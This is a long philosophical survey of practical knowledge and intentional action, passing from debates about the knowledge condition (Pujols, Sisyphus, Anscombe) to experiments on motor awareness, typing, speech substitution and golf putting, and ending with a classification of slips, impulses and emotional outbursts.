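Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, look for cases in which nobody could attribute the agent's success to luck. Their example is the baseball player Albert Pujols, who had a batting average of .359 in 2003. He got a hit in about 36 of every 100 official attempts, while the average player in the league got about 26. Suppose that during one swing he believes he is getting a hit, and he is. They say that he gets the hit intentionally, because it comes from years of practice and superb control, but they deny that he knows he is getting it.

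They deny this because they think that knowledge has to be *safe*. A person knows something only if their belief is true in most of the situations that could easily have come about and in which they form it in the same way. A standard illustration is a traveller who correctly believes that he is pointing at a barn, unaware that nearly everything else in the area that looks like a barn is a painted front. Most philosophers say that he does not know it is a barn. Pujols is in a similar position, because if he forms the same belief on every swing, he will be wrong more often than right.

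Shepherd and Carter argue that even if knowledge does not require safety, the same result follows on other theories of knowledge. On Ernest Sosa's theory, for example, knowledge must come from a reliable ability to form true beliefs. They suggest that "reliable" means being right about nine times in ten, which is far above any batting average.

Carlotta Pavese has suggested a weaker condition, that an agent need only know that success is sufficiently *likely*. Shepherd and Carter reply with two basketball players who misjudge their chances. Ticha has an even chance of making a shot but thinks the chance is one in four, and Marcus makes about 35 per cent of his shots but believes every one is going in. Both make some of their shots intentionally, though neither knows the odds.

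A defender of the knowledge condition will probably say that Pujols intentionally swings at the ball and only hopes for a hit. This is not absurd, since he fails nearly two times in three. It is harder to say the same of a footballer taking a penalty, because players score about three-quarters of the time. If she picks her corner, strikes the ball there and scores, it would be odd to say that she didn't score on purpose. Yet a belief that she will score is hardly safe if such beliefs are wrong one time in four. Shepherd and Carter also give the example of Beth, who tries to crack an egg without letting any run down the side of the bowl, and often fails. If nobody does such things intentionally, then people do much less intentionally than they suppose.

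### Sisyphus cleans the floor

Piñeros Glasscock has an argument against the knowledge condition that does not rely on judgments about a baseball example. He adapts it from Timothy Williamson, who used it to show that people do not always know whether they feel cold. In his example, Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the Underworld with river water. The water is clear at noon but slowly gets dirtier, and by midnight it is much filthier than the floor. At noon Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floor and knows it. At midnight he is still mopping, but he is only spreading dirt, and he knows that too.

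Piñeros Glasscock then divides the day into milliseconds. Sisyphus cannot tell the water at one millisecond from the water at the next. So if he knows at one moment that he is cleaning the floor, he must still be cleaning it a millisecond later, because otherwise he could too easily have been wrong. Piñeros Glasscock calls this a margin for error. Sisyphus knows at noon that he is cleaning, so he is still cleaning a millisecond later. By the knowledge condition, he then knows that he is cleaning, so he is also cleaning a millisecond after that. Repeating these two steps enough times implies that he is cleaning the floor at midnight, which is false. Piñeros Glasscock concludes that we should reject the knowledge condition.

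One reply is that an act, unlike a feeling of cold, may well change when the agent pays more attention to it. The Blog of the APA's *Comment on Action and Luminosity* (2018) observes that this type of argument assumes that finding out whether something is so does not affect whether it is so. Piñeros Glasscock designed his example to avoid this problem, since Sisyphus is concentrating the whole time.

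Another reply is that Sisyphus himself determines whether he is cleaning, because he stops cleaning when he stops intending to clean. But he doesn't control how dirty the water is. Piñeros Glasscock illustrates the problem with Anscombe's example of a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or receiving reports. Suppose that today he is directing an electrician who carries out his orders perfectly, but every other worker on the site ignores him. His orders made his belief about the wiring true. But he could easily have been directing one of the others, so he doesn't know about the wiring, just as the traveller doesn't know about the barn.

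Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, defend a version of the condition that they think escapes the argument. Shepherd and Carter reply that it does not escape their own argument. Sisyphus gradually loses control as the water gets dirtier, whereas Pujols, the batter, may have exactly as much control when he misses as when he hits, so his case seems the more serious threat. Someone who distrusts arguments built from millions of tiny steps can reject the margin for error, though this creates problems for their theory of knowledge, and they will still have to address the cases of penalties and eggs.

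### Four accounts of where the knowledge comes from

Agents usually know what they are doing, and they seldom have to watch themselves to find out. Philosophers have proposed several mechanisms to explain this without relying on Aquinas.

David Velleman, who complained that Anscombe's conception looked "epistemically mysterious", starts from the idea that people want to understand what they are doing, and so tend to do what they already expect to do. In his example, a man walking up Fifth Avenue suddenly realises he has no idea what he is doing, and stops. On Velleman's account, he will set off again once he has an answer. If so, we know what we are doing largely because we avoid doing what we would not understand.

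But a belief that I form in the hope of making it true looks rather like wishful thinking. It is reasonable only if I have grounds for thinking that I will succeed, and the desire to understand myself does not provide such grounds. Velleman claims only that agents *believe* they are doing what they intend, which is weaker than Anscombe's claim that they know it. Davidson's copier is a counterexample even to the weaker claim, because he intends to make ten legible copies but has no confidence that the tenth is legible.

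Kieran Setiya also holds that intention involves belief. On his view, to intend to paint a wall is partly to believe that one is painting it or is going to. The painter is entitled to form the intention and the belief together, without waiting for evidence that any paint has gone on, because he knows how to paint a wall and knows that he will do it if he intends to.

Schwenkler (2011), in *Perception and Practical Knowledge*, objects that people sometimes fail at things they are able to do. A decorator may be able to paint a wall a uniform shade of yellow, and may be doing so, but because getting the paint even is tricky, he has to look at the wall to know that he has managed it. Setiya has since weakened his claim to require only that an agent become more confident that he is doing the thing.

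Sarah Paul thinks intentions are not beliefs. On her account, I know what I intend, I know that I usually do what I intend, and I know of nothing in my circumstances that would prevent it. I infer from this that I am doing it. The inference is often unconscious, and fast enough that I seem simply to know. I may have used my eyes to learn about my circumstances, but I have not observed the act itself.

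Schwenkler doubts that this preserves the difference between the agent and everyone else. If I tell a friend what I intend, she can draw the same conclusion from the same premises. Paul could answer that I, unlike my friend, don't have to be told what I intend. But then the agent has special knowledge only of the intention, and Anscombe wanted it to extend to the act. Peter Carruthers disputes even the special knowledge of intention, arguing that people have to interpret themselves to learn what they have decided. Schwenkler also raises the case of a man steering a boat through a narrow passage in a storm. In such conditions he cannot infer from his intention that he is on course, so he has to watch the rocks, although he is steering between them intentionally.

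Lucy O'Brien tries to explain this knowledge without inference or a prior belief. On her account, a person who acts chooses among the things she grasps as possible for her to do, and her awareness of the act comes with making that choice. If I raise my left arm when I could have raised my right, I do not need to find out afterwards which one I picked. The account works well for simple bodily movements, but it does not cover painting the wall yellow, because I can choose to do that and be wrong about what is in the tin. People also do not seem to survey their options before each word of a conversation, though they generally know what they are saying.

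Schwenkler proposes that an agent's knowledge of what he is doing is special because of how he uses it, whatever its source. He borrows Brian O'Shaughnessy's example of a conductor listening to his orchestra. The conductor hears the same music as the audience, and he could not go on conducting without hearing it. But he listens in order to shape what comes next, while they listen to find out what it is. This proposal fits the man in the boat better than the other accounts do. It is less helpful with Mara and the restaurant bill, because it doesn't explain how she could say that she was adding it up without having listened to herself.

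### Weaker conditions, and knowing one's purpose

Davidson kept a weaker condition, that a person who acts must know what he is doing under at least one description. The copier knows that he is writing, and Pujols knows that he is swinging a bat. Piñeros Glasscock thinks that cases of gradual change refute this condition too. He imagines a blindfolded volunteer who keeps moving one finger while a drug slowly paralyses it. At some point she is still moving it but can no longer tell that she is, and "moving my finger" seems to be the most basic description available. One could reply that she still knows she is *trying* to move it, so he gives a second case in which the volunteer is exhausted rather than drugged. As she drifts off to sleep, her trying fades into an idle wish, and at some point she cannot tell which it is.

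These are very unusual ways of moving a finger, so they don't rule out a claim about what normally happens, just as the existence of tailless cats doesn't make it false that cats have tails. Schwenkler, in a later book on Anscombe, treats acting with knowledge as the standard case and thinks that something special must explain each exception. Shepherd and Carter doubt that exceptions are so rare and would instead put control at the centre of intentional action. Piñeros Glasscock suggests that the will may have the function of producing practical knowledge even if it doesn't always do so. Sight, similarly, has the function of giving us knowledge of our surroundings, even though seeing a barn doesn't always let us know that it is one.

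In both exceptions, the agent is unsure of the result but knows his aim, since he would use that aim to decide whether the attempt had gone wrong. Pujols does not know whether he is getting a hit, but he knows that he is swinging in order to get one. The copier, likewise, knows why he is pressing. A person who is intentionally doing something difficult may therefore know his purpose better than he knows whether he is doing it.

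Mara knew her purpose in adding up the bill, but what had led her to check it was less certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* raises a related difficulty with the example of Larry, who wants a haircut and also a bottle of cream soda, which his barber sells. Either desire would make sense of a trip to the barber, but he goes only because he wants the haircut. Davidson argued that this "because" must be causal, since nothing else distinguishes the reason Larry acted on from a reason he merely had. If so, Larry makes a causal claim when he says why he went, and he could be wrong. Speaks makes a similar objection to Anscombe, pointing out that people who deceive themselves act intentionally while holding false beliefs about why.

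Even someone who is right about his aim may not know what caused him to adopt it. The man at the pump can explain that he is poisoning the leaders so that better people will govern, and still not know that he agreed to the plan because the man who proposed it had flattered him.

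## How much of a movement or a sentence the agent keeps track of

The man at the pump knows that he is refilling the cistern, but he would probably struggle to say how far his elbow bends at each stroke. Psychologists have tried to measure how much of this detail people are aware of, often by secretly changing what people see or hear of their own acts and then asking them what they did.

### Comparing a movement with its predicted result

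Many of these experiments bear on the *comparator model* of action. On this model, a movement involves four steps:

1. The brain sends a command to the muscles.
2. From a copy of the command, it predicts how the movement will look and feel.
3. The movement takes place, and signals about it arrive from the eyes, muscles, joints and skin.
4. The brain compares these signals with the prediction.

If the signals match the prediction, the movement carries on and the person hardly notices it. If they don't, the brain adjusts the movement, and the person notices the mismatch if it is large enough. Supporters of the model also use it to explain how people distinguish their own acts from things that happen to them. It is hard to tickle yourself, for example, because your brain has already predicted the touch.

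Suppose Nadia is moving a pen 20 centimetres straight ahead. She can't see her hand, only a dot on a screen that normally moves as the pen does. Call straight ahead 0 degrees, and suppose she notices a mismatch only when it is more than 30 degrees. Her brain sends a command for 0 degrees and predicts that the dot will move at 0 degrees. But a computer has secretly turned the dot's path 20 degrees to the right:

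*mismatch = direction seen − direction predicted = 20° − 0° = 20°*

This mismatch is below 30 degrees, so Nadia notices nothing, but she still steers left until the dot moves straight ahead. Her hand is now heading 20 degrees to the left, although she would say it was going straight. If the computer turns the path by 60 degrees instead, she steers left as before, but this time she also notices that something is wrong.

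The example omits that once Nadia steers left, her brain has sent a leftward command, so it should predict that the dot will go left. The dot instead goes straight ahead, where she wants it but 20 degrees from the prediction. The model therefore has to compare the result with the prediction and, separately, with the goal.

I made up the threshold of 30 degrees, but subjects performing a tracking task in *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation* did notice a turn of 60 degrees. They could not tell a turn of 20 degrees from no turn at all, although it made their paths less accurate.

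### A line that looks straight

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, put thirteen people in much the same position as Nadia. The subjects traced lines straight ahead on a graphics tablet while a mirror hid their hand and showed them the line from a computer screen. On some trials the computer turned the line to the left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees, and the subjects consistently moved their hand the other way, which made the line look straight.

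After each trial, the experimenters asked the subjects which way they thought their hand had moved. The subjects grossly underestimated how far it had gone off course. Over a line of 20 centimetres, a turn of 10 degrees would put the hand about 3.5 centimetres to one side. Nine subjects got the side wrong, and only four got it right. The experimenters also had the subjects draw the direction with their eyes closed, in case they found it hard to put into words, but they did poorly at this too.

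Fourneret and Jeannerod suggest that people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate, but the results don't require such a strong conclusion. The subjects saw a straight line while their hand moved at a slant, so they may have had some feeling of the slant but trusted their eyes. Outside the laboratory, sight and feeling seldom conflict. Still, what the subjects saw had a large effect on where they thought their hand was going, even though they were steering it themselves.

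Other experiments show people correcting a movement without knowing it. Goodale, Pélisson and Prablanc (1986) asked people to point at a target and sometimes shifted it by several degrees during a rapid eye movement. The subjects didn't see the shift, but they adjusted their reach to the new position. Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod (1991) found that when people noticed that a target had jumped, they had already been correcting the movement for more than a fifth of a second.

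These findings fit the comparator model but are a weak test of it, because a supporter can choose the threshold for noticing after seeing the results.

But people do not depend entirely on feedback. Simon Gandevia and colleagues (2006) found that when anaesthesia blocks the signals from a limb, people still have a sense of its position, apparently based on the commands they send to the muscles. This supports Anscombe's claim that we can know where our limbs are without relying on sensation, at least when the limbs follow those commands.

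### Typists who believe the screen

Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump (2010) describe a similar experiment with skilled typists in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists*. While the typists worked, the computer secretly corrected some of their mistakes on the screen and inserted mistakes into some words they had typed correctly. When asked to report their errors, the typists mostly relied on what the screen showed. They took credit for the words the computer had corrected and blame for the mistakes it had inserted.

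But their typing speed depended on what their fingers had done. People tend to slow down just after making a mistake. The typists did this after their own mistakes, even those the computer had corrected, but not after mistakes it had inserted. So if a typist typed "thier" and the screen showed "their", she would probably say that she had typed the word correctly, although she had slowed down after the mistake.

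Logan and Crump conclude that typists detect errors in two ways, by checking the screen and by checking their keystrokes, and that their reports depend mainly on the screen. This bears on Hertzberg's complaint that it is arbitrary to suppose that unnoticed thoughts guide a skilled performance. The slowing shows that some process in the typist distinguished her real mistakes from the inserted ones when she did not, but it isn't evidence of a *thought*. She is still not alive to what she is doing in Ryle's sense, because she cannot say why she slowed down.

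Typists also find it hard to say where the keys are. In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), skilled typists judged the direction from one letter to another on a standard keyboard. Those who imagined the keyboard were slower and less accurate than those who could look at one or who typed the two letters before answering. Typing the letters may have helped because it let them notice where their fingers went, in which case they were learning about their own movements by observation.

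### Speakers who hear a different word

A typist has little reason to care which finger pressed a key, but a speaker chooses a word for its meaning, so we might expect her to be much surer of which word she said. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* by having people say one word while they heard themselves say another.

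According to the comparator model, a speaker has a clear message in mind and checks her words against it, so she should easily detect a substituted word. Lind and colleagues contrast this with an *inferential model*, in which speakers often begin with only a rough idea of what they will say. Speakers then work out what they have said partly by listening to themselves, much as another listener would. The inferential model is compatible with people correcting their mistakes and sometimes rehearsing a sentence beforehand.

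The researchers recruited 83 Swedish speakers and analysed the results of 78, after technical problems with the other five. The participants took a Stroop test, in which they had to name the colour of the ink used to print the name of a different colour. They saw 250 words, each for a fifth of a second, and heard their own voices through headphones that muffled other sound. The experimenter recorded them saying "grey" and "green" (*grå* and *grön*, which sound fairly alike). Four times during the test, he played one of these recordings while they were saying the other word.

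For example, when the word "green" appeared in grey ink, the speaker would correctly say "grey" but hear her own voice say "green". The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen. The substituted word was always the printed one, which people taking the test have to avoid saying.

When the recording began within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the speaker's own word, speakers detected only 32 per cent of the substitutions. This figure includes people who were vaguely confused and people who said that they had noticed something odd only after the researchers had explained the trick. When the timing was worse, they detected just over half. The researchers sorted the 91 undetected substitutions by how the speakers responded:

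| What the speaker did | Number of trials |
|---|---|
| Reported saying the substituted word | 35 |
| Corrected herself, for instance with "I mean grey" | 15 |
| Gave the word she had really said, but later explained that she was correcting a mistake | 27 |
| Left it unclear what she believed | 14 |

The speaker therefore believed she had said the substituted word in 77 of the 91 trials (85 per cent). The difficulty of the question doesn't explain this, since people answered it correctly after 99.4 per cent of ordinary trials.

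Sophie Meekings and colleagues objected in 2015 that speakers had really detected about 73 per cent of the substitutions. In their reply, *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015) defend leaving out every trial after a speaker's first detection. Once someone has caught one substitution, she starts looking for more, and both models predict that she will find them.

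The two sides disagree mainly about what to count. Of the 284 successful substitutions, the researchers left out 129 because they came after a first detection. Speakers detected 64 of the rest, and another 14 cases were unclear. If we count the 129 and the 14 as detections, the total is 207 out of 284, or 73 per cent. Lind and colleagues are right that we can learn little from this figure about how people monitor themselves when they have had no warning.

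But their own figure of 32 per cent can mislead too. They stopped counting each speaker's trials after her first detection, so the 64 detections must come from 64 different people. This means about four in five of the 78 speakers eventually suspected something, though often only vaguely. The fairest figure may be the 38 per cent of first substitutions that speakers detected, since nobody had any warning at that point.

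Meekings and colleagues also objected that the recordings did not sound the way people's voices normally sound to them, because we hear ourselves partly through the bones of the skull, which the headphones could not block. Perhaps the recording only distracted the speakers, as a stranger talking over them might have done. The researchers would have had to test somebody else's voice to rule this out. The researchers reply that a more realistic recording would probably have fooled even more people, and that the inferential model allows speakers to rely on any voice that is plausible enough in context. This answers the objection, but it means the experiment doesn't show anything special about hearing one's *own* voice.

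Other experiments suggest that people accept some very odd voices as their own. In *Perceiving a Stranger's Voice as Being One's Own* (Zheng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2011), people who heard a stranger's voice as they spoke took it for a modified version of their own. *Speaking with an alien voice* (Franken, Hartsuiker and colleagues, 2020), which shares three authors with the word experiment, gave speakers a high-pitched voice unlike their own. The speakers still adjusted their pitch when it shifted unexpectedly, as they did with their normal voice. Neither experiment repeats the main test, which changed the word itself. But Zheng and colleagues found that their illusion broke down when the voice no longer matched what the person was saying, which is some evidence that a wrong word can be easy to detect, at least when a stranger says it.

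The third dispute is about the Stroop test. Meekings and colleagues think the effort of not reading the printed word leaves people with less capacity to monitor their speech. Lind and colleagues think the test makes monitoring unusually easy, because each trial has one right answer, people can remember the colour they have just seen, and they know they rarely make mistakes. Both sides may be right. A speaker who has just stopped herself from saying "green" knows that it is wrong, but she also finds it easy to believe that she said it. The researchers accept that if people named a picture of a cat and heard themselves say "mat", they would probably distrust what they heard.

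The table also shows that in 42 of the 77 trials in which speakers accepted the substituted word, they went on to give or repeat the right one. In those trials they knew which word they should have said and were wrong only about whether they had said it. Lind and colleagues suggest that speakers' intentions may be indefinite until they hear themselves, but the experiment does not show this, since a speaker who corrects "green" to "grey" seems to have had a definite word in mind all along. Lind and colleagues could reply that she was only remembering the colour on the screen, but then the experiment cannot establish how definite her intention was. It does show that hearing a plausible mistake in one's own voice is often enough to make one believe that one made it.

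In *Semantic Self-monitoring in Speech*, Lind (2014) also questions an argument that speakers must check their words internally before saying them. People sometimes break off within 350 milliseconds of a mistake, and researchers had assumed that nobody could hear a mistake and stop so quickly. Lind warned speakers that he would sometimes alter what they heard, and asked them to stop as soon as this happened. More than half of their interruptions came within 350 milliseconds, and a few came within 100. Because the speakers had not made the mistakes themselves, they could only have been reacting to the sound. Speakers may still check their words internally, but these quick interruptions are not good evidence that they do.

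### Golfers who forget how they putted

In *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance* (2001), Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked novice and expert golfers to write down how they had made their last putt, in enough detail for a friend to repeat it. On average, the novices listed about two more mechanical steps than the experts, such as how to position the hands or swing the putter. Beilock and Carr concluded that skilled golfers can putt without attending to each step.

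In *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution*, experienced golfers putted just as accurately while listening for particular words as when they were only putting, and they remembered more of the words than novices did. But when the researchers gave them a strangely shaped putter that disrupted their usual stroke, they remembered their putts in much more detail. So skilled golfers can describe a stroke, but they seem to attend to its steps mainly when their usual technique stops working.

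Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson argue in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting* that Beilock and Carr asked the wrong question. The golfers had to explain a putt to a friend, which is different from reporting what they had been thinking. Experts might leave out what seemed obvious, or fill gaps from their general knowledge of golf. The golfers also had to wait until the putt was over, and by then, like the absent-minded driver, they might have forgotten some of their thoughts.

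Arsal and colleagues asked 52 student golfers to think aloud while they putted from about one and two metres. Half were fairly serious players, with an average handicap of about 4, and the rest averaged about 23. The better players reported more thoughts overall, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many thoughts they reported about mechanics. Both groups reported more thoughts on harder putts.

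These results suggest that good golfers do not putt absent-mindedly. They resemble Ryle's mountaineer, who keeps adapting to the ground. But they think more often about how to play the putt than about how to move their arms. Arsal and colleagues cite a proposal by Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain that skilled people mainly need conscious control over strategy, because the mechanics change less from one occasion to the next. For example, an experienced driver has to think about the traffic but seldom about how to brake.

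Skilled people can still attend to the mechanics of their movements when they want to. Beilock and others found that experienced golfers putted worse when made to monitor part of their stroke. But when John Toner and Aidan Moran let expert golfers choose a flaw in their own technique and correct it, the golfers putted no worse. So a golfer may not need to know what her wrists are doing, but she can sometimes make their movement part of what she is trying to do.

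### What the agent meant to do

Anscombe can accept most of these findings, because her claim that people know what they are doing without observation covers only what they are doing intentionally. The people tracing lines meant to make a straight line, not to move their hand 10 degrees to the left, much like the person in her example who keeps a distant object level by working a handle. The golfers meant to hole the ball, and the typists meant to type words rather than to move particular fingers.

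This reply doesn't work for the speakers, because "saying 'grey'" is what they meant to do. It also doesn't work for a typist who believes she typed "their" when the computer corrected what she typed.

A defender of Anscombe could point out that the experimenters asked what people *had* done, whereas Anscombe was writing about what people know while they are acting. Perhaps the speaker knew that she was saying "grey" and lost this knowledge a moment later, when the headphones gave her misleading evidence. Similarly, someone who has counted her change correctly may stop believing her own count if the cashier insists that she is wrong. The experiment doesn't rule out this explanation. But if it is right, hearing the wrong word can make the speaker lose her knowledge before anyone can ask her about it, so asking her is a poor way to find out whether she ever had it.

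Suppose Anscombe's shopper puts butter in his basket, as his list says, and somebody swaps it for margarine while his back is turned. When he looks down, he thinks he must have picked up the wrong packet. This time the mistake is in his judgment, not his performance. He did what he meant to do, but he relied on what he saw and concluded that he hadn't. The speakers made the same kind of mistake by relying on what they heard.

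This favours Schwenkler's view that an agent's knowledge can guide an act and still depend on perception. A speaker who hears herself say "green" and adds "I mean grey" is like the conductor in his example. This does not show that she always needs to hear herself to know what she is saying, since people can talk with their ears blocked.

The Stroop test also gave speakers one right word to aim at, which they could use to correct what they thought they had said. Lind and colleagues contrast this with trying to make a pithy remark at a dinner party. There a speaker may have no particular word in mind beforehand, so if she hears herself say something unexpected, she may have nothing definite to compare it with.

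## Jokes, slips and outbursts that surprise the person who makes them

A speaker at a dinner party may know that she means to tease her host without having particular words in mind. Ryle seems to leave little room for this, because he groups other spur-of-the-moment acts with the joke that surprises its maker. But people call very different acts spontaneous, and in some the agent knows exactly what she is doing. One way to sort them is to ask "Why did you do that?" in Anscombe's sense and see whether the agent gives a reason, says she had none, or refuses the question.

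| Kind of act | Example | Reply to "Why?" | What the agent knows at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick but intentional | Running to help a stranger who has collapsed | "He needed help" | What she is doing and what for |
| Impulse | Throwing a pebble into the sea | "No particular reason" | What she is doing, and that she has no further aim |
| Expression | Crying as a train leaves | "He's gone until spring" | Usually that she is crying, and what about |
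| Act out of emotion | Kicking a car that won't start | "I was furious" | What she is doing, though not always how angry she is |
| Idle movement | Running the tongue along the teeth | "Was I?" or "I was just fiddling" | Often nothing, until she notices |
| Slip | Counting "nine, ten, jack, queen" | "I didn't mean to" | What she means to do, but not that she has gone wrong |
| Purpose recognised later | Quarrelling with a friend without realising that one wants to end the friendship | "I'm not!", and a reason much later | That she is arguing, but not what for |

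### Acting at once, and acting for no reason

In *What makes an intentional action spontaneous?*, Leferman (2025) contrasts a passer-by who rushes over to a collapsing person with someone who carries out a long-held plan. Both act intentionally. If a policeman stopped the passer-by halfway across the road, she could say what she was doing and why. She had no thought of crossing ten seconds earlier, but once she is running she is ready for the next step. Ryle's own account of knowing what one is doing requires little more than that, so his remark about sudden acts is too general.

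John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), distinguishes two kinds of intention. A person forms a *prior intention* before acting. Krueger and Salice, in *Towards a wide approach to improvisation*, compare it to a decision, which ends deliberation and commits the person to one of the options. An *intention in action* is the intention a person has while acting, and Searle thinks that many intentional acts have only this. A man who suddenly hit somebody may say, if asked, that he didn't form the intention first, he just hit him. He may be shocked, since he had never decided to do it, but he knew while he was swinging his fist that he was hitting someone.

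Leferman argues that an act is spontaneous because the agent goes straight from a reason to the act, with no reasoning in between, and not because the act is fast. This sensibly excludes a chess player who works out a combination in two seconds. It is harder to apply to a tennis player who tries a drop shot in the middle of a rally. Narboux (2020) takes this example from John McDowell in *Anscombe's Account of Voluntary Action in Intention*. The player has not planned the shot and does not reflect on it, but Narboux thinks she has evidently worked out what to do, because she plays it as a way of winning the point, and it is a way of winning the point only in that rally. By this standard the passer-by reasoned too, since she ran in order to help. It may be safer to say only that neither she nor the tennis player stopped to think.

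Someone who throws a pebble into the sea knows what she is doing but says she had no particular reason. Anscombe compared this answer to replying "None" to "How much money do you have?" O'Brien thinks in *Actions and questions* that the comparison fails. "None" gives an amount of money, zero, whereas a person who answers "No reason" is correcting the questioner's assumption that there was a reason, much as she might say "I didn't steal the tarts!" when asked why she stole them. If so, Anscombe's question "Why?" does not properly apply to some intentional acts, and she cannot use it to define them.

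O'Brien holds that such agents still know what they are doing. A woman who raises her hand for no reason knows that she is raising it. She also knows that she is not doing it to stretch her muscles or to catch a friend's eye, which is how she can confidently say "no reason".

"I don't know why I did it" is, in Anscombe's words, "a curious intermediary case". Narboux explains that someone who gives this reply admits that the question was fair but has no answer to offer. Unlike a person who says "no reason", she doesn't claim to know that there is nothing more to find out. She has to look at her act much as a bystander would, and she may well listen if a friend suggests a motive.

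### Tears, kicks and drumming fingers

Suppose a woman is crying on a station platform as a train pulls out. A stranger asks her why, and she says, "He's gone until spring." She knows why she is crying without having to examine herself, but her answer does not give an aim. If she had said "To make him stay", the stranger would have suspected her of faking the tears. If she had said that the wind had got into her eyes, she would have been telling the stranger that he had misunderstood what he saw. Some philosophers who follow Anscombe have therefore suggested that when we ask "Why?" about crying or smiling, we are asking a different question, namely what the tears or the smile are about.

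People cannot always say straight away why they reacted as they did. Someone watching a film she considers sentimental rubbish may notice that her cheeks are wet. She has learned from observation that she is crying, and she now has to work out which scene upset her.

Rosalind Hursthouse (1991) wrote about outbursts that involve more deliberate movement, which she called *arational* acts. According to Bloom's *Explaining Emotional Outbursts*, she set three conditions for them: the act is intentional, the agent does not do it for a reason, and the agent would not have done it if not in the grip of an emotion. Her examples include jumping for joy, shouting at objects in anger and tearing one's clothes in grief. She meant them as counterexamples to Davidson's theory that every intentional act has a reason, consisting of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it.

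A man kicks his car because he is angry at it for failing. A defender of Davidson could say that he does it to relieve his feelings, but if that were his aim, kicking a cushion would work just as well and hurt his foot less.

Anscombe allowed that past events can give someone a reason to act. Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* explains that she counted revenge and gratitude as reasons rather than mere causes, because the agent sees what happened as good or bad and his own act as doing good or harm. A woman who tears up a lover's letters because he lied to her may see her act this way, at least if he is going to find the pieces. The man who kicks his car is unlikely to think that he is harming it in return for its harming him, so Hursthouse seems right that he had no reason for the kick in the usual sense, though we can understand it perfectly well. He still knows that he is kicking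 the car, even if he may not realise how angry he is until his toe hurts.

People making idle movements come much closer to not knowing what they are doing. In *The Will* (1980), Brian O'Shaughnessy describes someone who suddenly notices that he has been moving his tongue. He had no aim in doing so and was unaware of it, yet it was something he did, unlike the movements of his gut. O'Shaughnessy called such acts *sub-intentional*, meaning not intentional under any description, but he still thought the person was in some sense trying to move his tongue.

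Helen Steward agrees that people who fidget are doing something, but she thinks O'Shaughnessy attributes too much mental activity to them. It is odd to say that a man is trying to do something when he doesn't know he is doing it and has no wish to. Steward would rather say that he moves his own body and has the power to stop, without adding a mental event that starts each movement. The power to stop also distinguishes moving one's tongue from a tic, which a person may notice but be unable to stop.

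Thomas Aquinas held that when a man strokes his beard while thinking about something else, this is an act *of a human being* but not a *human act*, because it does not come from deliberation. Anscombe repeated the point in her later work, but in *Intention* she had said that we call such movements voluntary rather than intentional. Narboux reconciles the two by taking her to mean "voluntary" in a merely physiological sense, in which stroking a beard differs from the jerk of the body as one falls asleep. Roger Teichmann takes Anscombe to hold that an act without a reason is only voluntary, while Schwenkler thinks she was merely reporting that people are not inclined to call such movements intentional.

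O'Brien, by contrast, describes a woman who drums her fingers on the table "very idly but intentionally". Whether that description is right depends on what the woman would say if her neighbour complained. She might say "Sorry, I'm only drumming," in which case she knew about it all along. But with her fingers moving in exactly the same way, she might instead look down at her hand and say "Was I?", which would suggest that she hadn't noticed.

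### Slips

The psychologist Donald Norman, who published a classification of slips in 1981, reports one by someone who had recently been playing cards. While counting pages at a copying machine, this person went on "eight, nine, ten, jack, queen, king". Norman called this a *capture error*, because a familiar sequence takes over from another that resembles it. Habitual sequences take over easily. Felletti observes that people typically carry out habitual acts without having in mind what they are doing, and may be planning their week at the same time.

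James Reason, another psychologist, asked 35 people to keep diaries of their slips for two weeks, and they recorded more than 400. About 40 per cent involved losing track of what they had already done or had meant to do, as when someone tries to pour a second kettle of water into a full teapot. The diaries could include only the slips that people noticed, so they are a poor guide to how many went unnoticed.

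If we ask the man at the copying machine why he said "jack", he will reject the question, because he did not mean to say it. He may add that he was playing cards last night, but that is a guess at the cause, and anyone who had played with him could make it too.

Yet he could recognise "jack" as a mistake only because he knew he was counting pages, so his surprise is evidence that he knew what he was trying to do. A slip is quite different from Mara's pun about the soles. When she said "I'd have sold mine for less", she said what she meant to say and had nothing to correct, but her words happened to have a second meaning. Her surprise shows that she had missed something about what she was doing.

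Freud thought that many apparent slips serve a purpose. One day his sister told him that his inkstand did not match his desk, and a few hours later he knocked its marble lid to the floor and broke it. He suggested that he had been hoping she would give him a better one. If he was right, he had an aim that he could not have stated at the time. But he inferred this aim from her remark and the accident, and his sister could have done the same.

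### A quarrel with an old friend

In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), David Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend makes some offhand comments, Velleman answers more and more sharply, and they part in anger. Later, he realises that his grievances had built up for weeks into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his remarks so hurtful.

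If the friend had asked during the quarrel why he was raising his voice, he might have said, "Because you never listen." If the friend had asked why he was ending their friendship, he would have rejected the question, since as far as he knew he had come to save it. Speaks (2004), in *Velleman's self-referential theory of action*, treats this as a case in which an unconscious belief and desire cause an act without making it intentional. That seems right about ending the friendship, but it isn't true of everything he did. He raised his voice and chose his words, and he presumably knew they were unkind.

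The man who knows he will shout at his brother over their father's will doesn't intend the quarrel he foresees, whereas Velleman's character intended a quarrel without foreseeing it. His later explanation may be wrong. He may simply have lost his temper and then found it more comfortable to believe that he had wanted to lose the friend. Velleman can stipulate that the explanation is correct because he made up the case, but a real person would have to weigh it against the evidence, as the friend would.

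### Was the joker trying to be funny?

Ryle says the surprised joker would not describe himself as having known what he was doing, or even as having been trying to make a joke. But Ryle did not think that what a person would say about himself settled the matter, as his example of the skater shows. So we should also look at how the joker behaves.

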